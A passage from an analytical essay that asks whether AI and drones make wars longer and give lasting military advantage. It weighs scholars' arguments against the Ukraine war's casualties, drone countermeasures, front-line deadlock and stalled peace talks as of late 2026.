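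Konaev expects a long war because the public at home doesn't object, while Gartzke expects one because the enemy isn't convinced to concede. Both could happen in the same war. Gartzke adds that if both armies use robots, the loser of a battle can build new ones and refuse to concede, so the winner will be tempted to attack factories and civilians.

Part of Gartzke's argument suggests that robots could make some wars shorter. A government that entered a war because it expected few casualties may leave after modest losses. He cites Somalia, where the deaths of 18 Americans in Mogadishu persuaded President Clinton to withdraw. An enemy will therefore look for the few soldiers who remain on the battlefield, or for civilians. In the invented example, such a government might quit after 600 casualties instead of 6,000. Even if robots cut its losses to 60 a month, it would quit after 10 months, sooner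 than it would have with no robots and the old limit. Gartzke supports his argument with theory and historical examples, not with a statistical test.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, makes the best counter-argument to Konaev, because she accepts that drones make a war easier to sustain but draws the opposite conclusion. Military theorists had long held that a threat is most believable when the government making it puts something at risk, such as the lives of its troops. In *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014), Zegart objects that sending troops shows a willingness to start a fight but not to continue it. A country with drones can credibly threaten to attack "all day long, with no risk to me". In a passage quoted in Roll Call's *The Drone Debate* (2015), she wrote that enemies used to count on Americans wanting their troops back, but drones don't "have families or come back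 in coffins".

An enemy that expects its opponent to quit in month 12 has a good reason to hold out until then. If it believes the opponent can fight indefinitely, holding out only adds to its losses, and it may do better to concede at once. Low casualties might therefore shorten a war, because they allow a government to keep fighting.

To test her view of threats, Zegart surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. The 259 Americans in the CNAS survey were a different group. Her results suggest that costly threats are less believable than theorists had assumed, according to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. She limits the claim to states with armed drones facing opponents without them, and she expects opponents to develop countermeasures.

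Zegart's survey covers continuing a war as well as threatening one, so it is more relevant than most research on drones. But it records what officers think about a threat, and an officer on a course in Washington has much less at stake than an insurgent fighting where he lives. When a government risks only machines, the enemy may infer that the government doesn't care enough to win, as Gartzke argues, or that it will never have to stop, as Zegart argues. The Taliban faced American drones for almost two decades without conceding, which supports Gartzke's view, although the Americans also had troops there whom the Taliban could hope to outlast.

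### Russia's losses

Russia has fought a long war with enormous casualties. By May 2026 it had suffered more than 1.2 million, with just under 500,000 soldiers lost, according to a Western estimate cited in *Rise of the machines* (Harding, 2026). By comparison, the United States left Vietnam after about 58,000 deaths. *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, puts Russia's later total above 1.5 million. Ukraine's defence ministry says that drones alone killed or wounded 302,000 Russians between January and late October (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). On Russia's worst day of the war, in November, Ukraine counted about 3,000 Russian casualties, or one every 29 seconds (Zoria, 2026, *One Russian soldier every 29 seconds*). Ukraine has an interest in high numbers,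 but the Western estimate is also very high.

A war can last a long time even when casualties are high. This doesn't contradict Konaev, who argues only that lower casualties can help to prolong a war. Russia's government will tolerate very high casualties, so it can fight for years at a terrible rate of loss, but it could fight for even longer at a lower rate. To use invented numbers again, a government that tolerates 2 million casualties can fight for 50 months at 40,000 a month, or about 71 months at 28,000.

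Russia does weaken the essay in another way, because Konaev's remark about Moscow's growing reluctance to risk its own troops described Syria well, but not a war that President Vladimir Putin treats as vital. The number of casualties a government will tolerate differs between governments, and between one government's wars, by far more than robots have changed losses so far. Predictions of how long a war will last should start with what the leaders think is at stake and whether anyone at home can punish them for continuing.

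Robots may prolong the war in Ukraine because both armies need soldiers, a reason that has little to do with public opinion. Russia is losing soldiers faster than it can recruit replacements, according to Harding. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands a Ukrainian army corps, has argued that units which make good use of robots could need up to 30 percent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026. An army that needs fewer infantry and loses fewer of them can hold its line for longer. For a country under invasion, the alternative may be defeat.

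## Do adaptation and attrition explain long wars better, and what does that mean for military advantage?

Adaptation and attrition explain the length of the war in Ukraine better than low casualties do. Both armies keep finding new ways to win engagements, the other side usually finds an answer within months, and neither has broken through. Step by step, the explanation runs like this:

1. One army introduces a new weapon or method and wins engagements with it.
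2. The enemy takes losses and works out what caused them.
3. It spreads out, digs in or builds a countermeasure, and the advantage shrinks.
4. The first army has not won the war by then, so the front stays roughly where it was.
5. Both armies replace their losses and try something new.

The war goes on until one side runs out of replacements, fails to find an answer in time, or agrees to stop. Step 4 can fail. Given a year, the French army might have learned to fight German tank divisions, but in 1940 Germany beat it in six weeks.

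### Drones and countermeasures

In the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, Ukraine destroyed Russian armoured columns with the help of large armed drones such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. Fox (2024) notes in *Obstructive Warfare*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, that jamming and air defences soon made these drones much less useful.

Small first-person-view (FPV) drones took their place, and by 2023 both armies were using them on a large scale. Each drone carries an explosive charge, and its pilot flies it into the target using video from its camera. The video and steering commands travel by radio, so a jammer transmitting on the same frequency can drown them out. By early 2024, soldiers were mounting jammers on vehicles and dugouts. Pilots switched to other frequencies, and the opposing side adjusted its jammers to cover them.

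In the spring of 2024, Russian units began flying FPV drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The signal runs through the fibre, so jamming has no effect. Ukraine fielded its own in large numbers in 2025. The weight of the spool reduces the explosives and batteries a drone can carry, and the fibre can snag or break. Soldiers now hang nets over supply roads, fire shotguns at the drones and hunt the pilots.

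Onboard guidance is another way around jamming. The pilot marks the target while the link still works, and image-recognition software steers the drone over the last stretch. Manufacturers began supplying such systems in 2024. Onboard guidance is the only step in the cycle that uses AI, and it is still unreliable. Zagorodnyuk (2026), Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, writes in a Carnegie Endowment paper, *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, that fully autonomous weapons often fall short of expectations and that humans still provide most of the intelligence behind drone warfare.

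A countermeasure can also work through a supplier. Russian pilots had used Starlink, the American satellite internet service, to steer long-range drones in real time far beyond the front. In February 2026, Ukraine succeeded in restricting that use.

The cycle has made movement near the front extremely dangerous. Drone units make up about 20 percent of Ukraine's forces but cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties, according to Zagorodnyuk. Large formations draw strikes before they reach the enemy, so the Russians have mostly given them up. Instead, they send forward a few soldiers at a time, who hide, slip between Ukrainian positions and wait for others.

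That method is now becoming less effective too. Konstantin Mashovets, a retired Ukrainian colonel, says that Ukrainian forces have become better at finding and killing the infiltrators, while Russia has fewer soldiers to send. Grenada Chronicle's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, adds that Russian attacks around Dobropillya, their main target, fell from 30 a day in October to 17 in November.

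### The war in December 2026

The front has barely moved. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, estimates that Russia gained less than 20 square kilometres in November. *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) reports that Black Bird Group, which also tracks the war, estimates that Russia lost 88. The two groups probably differ over how to count ground that Russian soldiers have entered but don't control. Either figure is less than 0.1% of the Ukrainian territory that Russia holds. By Kyiv's count, a record 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded that month.

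Ukraine has fared better than Russia in recent months. ISW judged in early November that Russian forces had lost the initiative in much of the theatre (Cole, 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*). The military analyst Giorgi Revishvili credits Ukraine's adaptation, above all its strikes on depots, headquarters and drone crews well behind the front (Cole, 2026, *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted*). But Ukraine has not broken through either. Black Bird Group puts Russia's net loss over three months at 257 square kilometres, equal to a square about 16 kilometres on each side.

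Technology explains only part of the deadlock. *Russia's Selective Adaptation*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, describes how the Russian army changes its tactics and equipment quickly but its command very slowly. The Kremlin treats initiative among junior officers as a political threat, and Russia has no corps of professional sergeants to take over when officers are killed. On this account, the army fails to build on local successes largely because headquarters can't coordinate a follow-up. A better-led army might have achieved more against the same drones.

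A deadlock at the front doesn't explain why the fighting continues either, since leaders who can't win can still make peace. Fenbert (2026) reports in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that US-brokered talks in Abu Dhabi ended on 11 November without a breakthrough, and that by 5 December the two sides had no date for the next round. Russia demands that Ukraine withdraw from the parts of the eastern Donbas region it still holds, and Ukraine refuses. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* that President Zelensky is ready to freeze the war on the current lines, but says Russia wants another 6,000 square kilometres. At ISW's rate for November, Russia would need at least 25 years to take that much.

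President Putin can keep making this demand partly because he has limited the war's political damage at home. According to RUSI, the Kremlin calls up reservists in a steady trickle instead of ordering a mass mobilisation. When Ukraine invaded the Kursk region in 2024, Moscow quickly said it was not using conscripts there, and it brought in North Korean troops.

Although it doesn't involve robots, this supports the political half of Konaev's argument. Attrition and adaptation explain why neither army has won in Ukraine, but the losing offensives continue for political reasons.

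### Konaev's later view

Konaev's comments on Ukraine emphasize attrition much more than her 2019 essay did. "Sustainment is the name of the game right now," she said in June 2022 in RFE/RL's *Why Ukrainian And Russian Forces Are Preparing For A Long War*. She said whoever could "grind it out for the longer haul" would gain leverage for a settlement or a ceasefire. She also said, as she had in the essay, that the end of the war would be a political decision.

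In 2019 Konaev treated sustainment as something AI would improve for one army. In the interview she compared two armies, each trying to outlast the other, and included outside influences such as Western arms deliveries, fuel prices and the world's attention. She didn't discuss AI. She also didn't attribute the war's length to low casualties, which would have made little sense when both armies were losing so many soldiers.

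The following year, she and Owen Daniels, a colleague at CSET, wrote two articles for Foreign Affairs. *Agile Ukraine, Lumbering Russia* (March 2023) praised Ukraine's ability to adapt. Ukrainian soldiers had moved quickly from simple shoulder-fired missiles to HIMARS, an American rocket launcher they used to hit Russian headquarters and ammunition depots. Konaev and Daniels wrote that Russia had shown "limited openness to new tactics or new technologies" and relied on more men and firepower. Despite Ukraine's adaptation, the front had barely moved for months.

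By September, Ukraine's summer offensive had run into minefields and prepared defences. The second article, *The Russians Are Getting Better* (2023), described a Russian army that was learning, and told Western readers that "this is a war of attrition". The contrast in the first article looked too sharp after six months.

None of this shows that Konaev held the same view in 2019. She also did not withdraw the essay's claim, which was about a different kind of war, an urban one in which one side has AI and a public that notices its dead.

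### Sensors that drive armies into cities

Amos Fox, a retired US Army officer, also predicts that AI will make wars longer, but he attributes this to how the enemy adapts rather than to public opinion. AI makes troops in the open easier to find and hit, so the enemy moves into trenches, bunkers and towns, where air strikes do less damage and the attacker has to clear them position by position. Fox expects wars of attrition, with more civilian deaths and ammunition shortages.

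He argues that long-range precision strikes work best against dense columns on predictable roads. American aircraft hit such columns during the Iraqi retreat from Kuwait in 1991, as did Azerbaijan's drones in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and Ukraine during the Russian advance of early 2022. Once the survivors disperse and dig in, the same weapons achieve much less.

Fox and Konaev therefore both predict long wars, but Konaev expects them to last because few soldiers die, while Fox expects them to last despite heavy casualties. The war in Ukraine fits Fox's account better. His account also explains the urban fighting that Konaev set out to study and took as given, because if he is right, AI will itself cause more of it.

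Fox's dismissal of precision strikes now looks too strong. In 2024 he called Ukraine's strikes on Russian command posts "ineffective at best". If Revishvili is right, cheaper drones and a steadier campaign have since made strikes behind the front much more useful, though they haven't ended the war. Fox also thinks armies could use AI to escape the trap, by flooding the enemy's data networks and sending autonomous systems ahead to disrupt its decisions before the infantry meet. No army has yet shown that this works on a large scale.

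### Can AI give a lasting advantage?

Minzarari (2020), a former Moldovan defence official, wrote *From Deception to Attrition* for the same call for essays as Konaev and addressed the same question. He argues that victory depends less on numbers than on "lethal exposure", the extent to which a force is within the enemy's range and the enemy knows where it is. In a perfect ambush, the attackers have almost no exposure and their victims have the maximum. AI would let an army see more, decide sooner and move before the enemy can aim.

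His model has 30 units fighting 100. The smaller force wins if it destroys more than 100 ÷ 30, or about 3.3, enemy units for each one it loses. At a rate of 4 to 1, it destroys all 100 and loses 25. But if every unit can fire at the enemy all the time, the larger force also delivers more than three times as much fire, so each of the 30 has to be about 11 times as effective as each opponent (3.3 × 3.3) to win.

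The model also leaves out adaptation. Suppose the smaller force destroys four enemy units for each one it loses, until it has destroyed 60 and lost 15. The enemy then finds a countermeasure that halves the ratio to 2 to 1. The smaller force's remaining 15 units destroy 30 more before they are lost, leaving the enemy with 10. Enemy reinforcements would make the outcome worse for the smaller force. The model describes a single engagement reasonably well, but Minzarari extends it to whole wars, in which both sides recruit, build and learn.

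His example of an early AI commander was a system that Russia reportedly tested in its Tsentr-2019 exercise to rank possible decisions for officers. Two and a half years later, Russia sent its columns towards Kyiv along a few roads.

In *The Quick and the Dead* (Hudson Institute, 2026), Clark, Crone and Patt argue that weapons lose their edge too quickly to provide a lasting advantage, but that the ability to learn can provide one. Engineers use data from each engagement to change the software, tactics or hardware, then test the change and send it to the whole force before the enemy reacts. The army that first builds the networks, test facilities and procedures for this could gain a "potentially insurmountable advantage".

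Their best example is the Black Sea. Ukrainian teams kept changing the hulls, payloads and software of their sea drones after each attack, and a small force drove Russia's fleet from open water. Ukraine could then ship grain from Odesa again, which brought in money for the war. This advantage has lasted for years, so the cycle of countermeasures doesn't always cancel a lead. But this success hasn't forced Russia to make peace. On land, where Russia also learns, Ukraine's faster start didn't bring a breakthrough.

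The Hudson report's historical example is Prussia. In the nineteenth century every large European state had railways and telegraphs, but only Prussia organised its army to use them, and it won its wars against Austria and France quickly. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, another Washington think tank, uses German railways to make the opposite point. In *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, he recalls that Germany's excellent railways and industry helped convince its leaders in 1914 that they could beat France fast and then turn on Russia, but Germany lost the war four years later.

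O'Hanlon warns more broadly that new technology often gives leaders a theory of easy victory, and that they start wars because of it. He cites American expectations in Vietnam and in Iraq in 2003, and Putin's in 2022. AI may be especially tempting because it seems to offer a quick way to eliminate the enemy's leaders. His examples show that such theories often fail, but he grants that quick victories happen, and he doesn't count the cases in which the theories succeeded.

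In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why the advantage may be smaller than it looks. They treat AI as a way to make predictions easily, such as whether an object in a picture is a tank. A prediction is useful only with good data and with judgment, meaning a decision about what matters and what risks are acceptable. AI makes good data and judgment more valuable but doesn't supply them. An enemy will therefore hide, plant false data and create situations that are new to the software, while commanders still have to decide what the war is for. The strike on the school in Minab, where the Americans relied on old data, shows the harm that bad data can do.

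In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay argues that businesses get good results from AI because they have plenty of data, repeated tasks and stable rules, and that war tends to destroy all of these. Writing in 2023, he underestimated how fast AI itself would improve, but his argument that enemies adapt has held up better. He writes that a swarm of AI drones might destroy a company of today's soldiers, but that the company would probably have changed by the time the swarm existed.

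Zagorodnyuk is somewhere between the two camps. He thinks that cheap precise weapons, constant surveillance and rapid adaptation have transformed war, and that armies which ignore this risk preparing for "a form of war that has lost its decisiveness". He means the older form, in which massed armour advances under friendly aircraft. He doesn't say that the new form is decisive. He writes that it favours the defender for now, and that this may not last.

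### Three kinds of advantage

Claims that AI brings "military advantage" often run together three different things.

| Advantage | What it requires | Ukraine so far |
|---|---|---|
| Winning engagements | Finding and hitting the enemy first | Each side gains an edge and usually loses it within months |
| Enduring longer | Replacing losses and keeping political support | Neither side has exhausted the other |
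| Securing a political result | Terms that the enemy accepts and keeps | No agreement on the Donbas |

Konaev's essay supports the first two but casts doubt on the third, because she feared the Pentagon's AI projects could make lasting political results harder to achieve.

Adaptation weakens the first two as well, because both are relative to the enemy's. If AI lets each army fight for a year longer, neither gains an advantage over the other, and the war may last a year longer. When the armies are evenly matched, endurance is still worth more than winning a series of engagements. As Konaev said in 2022, the side that can keep fighting has leverage when talks begin. Endurance may also be the only advantage a defender needs. Ukraine, for example, can achieve much of what it wants by not losing.

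### A very large lead

All of this assumes that the enemy has time to adapt. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that it might not. He expects AI to automate research and squeeze decades of military progress into a few years. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's superiority over Iraq in 1991, when the ground war lasted 100 hours.

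If he is right about the speed, the cycle described above stops at step 4, because the enemy loses before finding a countermeasure. Konaev doesn't address this case, since she assumes AI makes a difference in degree, not in kind. O'Hanlon's warning doesn't rule it out either, as he speaks of a "partial advantage".

Lindsay replies that such one-sided contests are rare. He calls Cortés's conquest of Mexico and the British victory at Omdurman in 1898 "exceptional outliers", and other armies have every reason to avoid similar defeats. A rival that foresees the other side's lead can copy the technology, steal it, hide among civilians or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Clark and colleagues add that the cloud computing, software tools and AI that armies need are available worldwide, which makes a long monopoly less likely. But the rarity of one-sided contests in the past doesn't rule out another,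 particularly if AI speeds up research as much as Aschenbrenner expects.

The Gulf War also shows that a lead of that size can achieve a limited political aim quickly. The coalition wanted Iraq out of Kuwait and achieved this within weeks, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. When the United States removed him in 2003, its army took Baghdad in about three weeks and then fought insurgents for years. Overwhelming superiority was enough to expel an army and topple a government, but it did not ensure that Iraqis would accept the government that followed.
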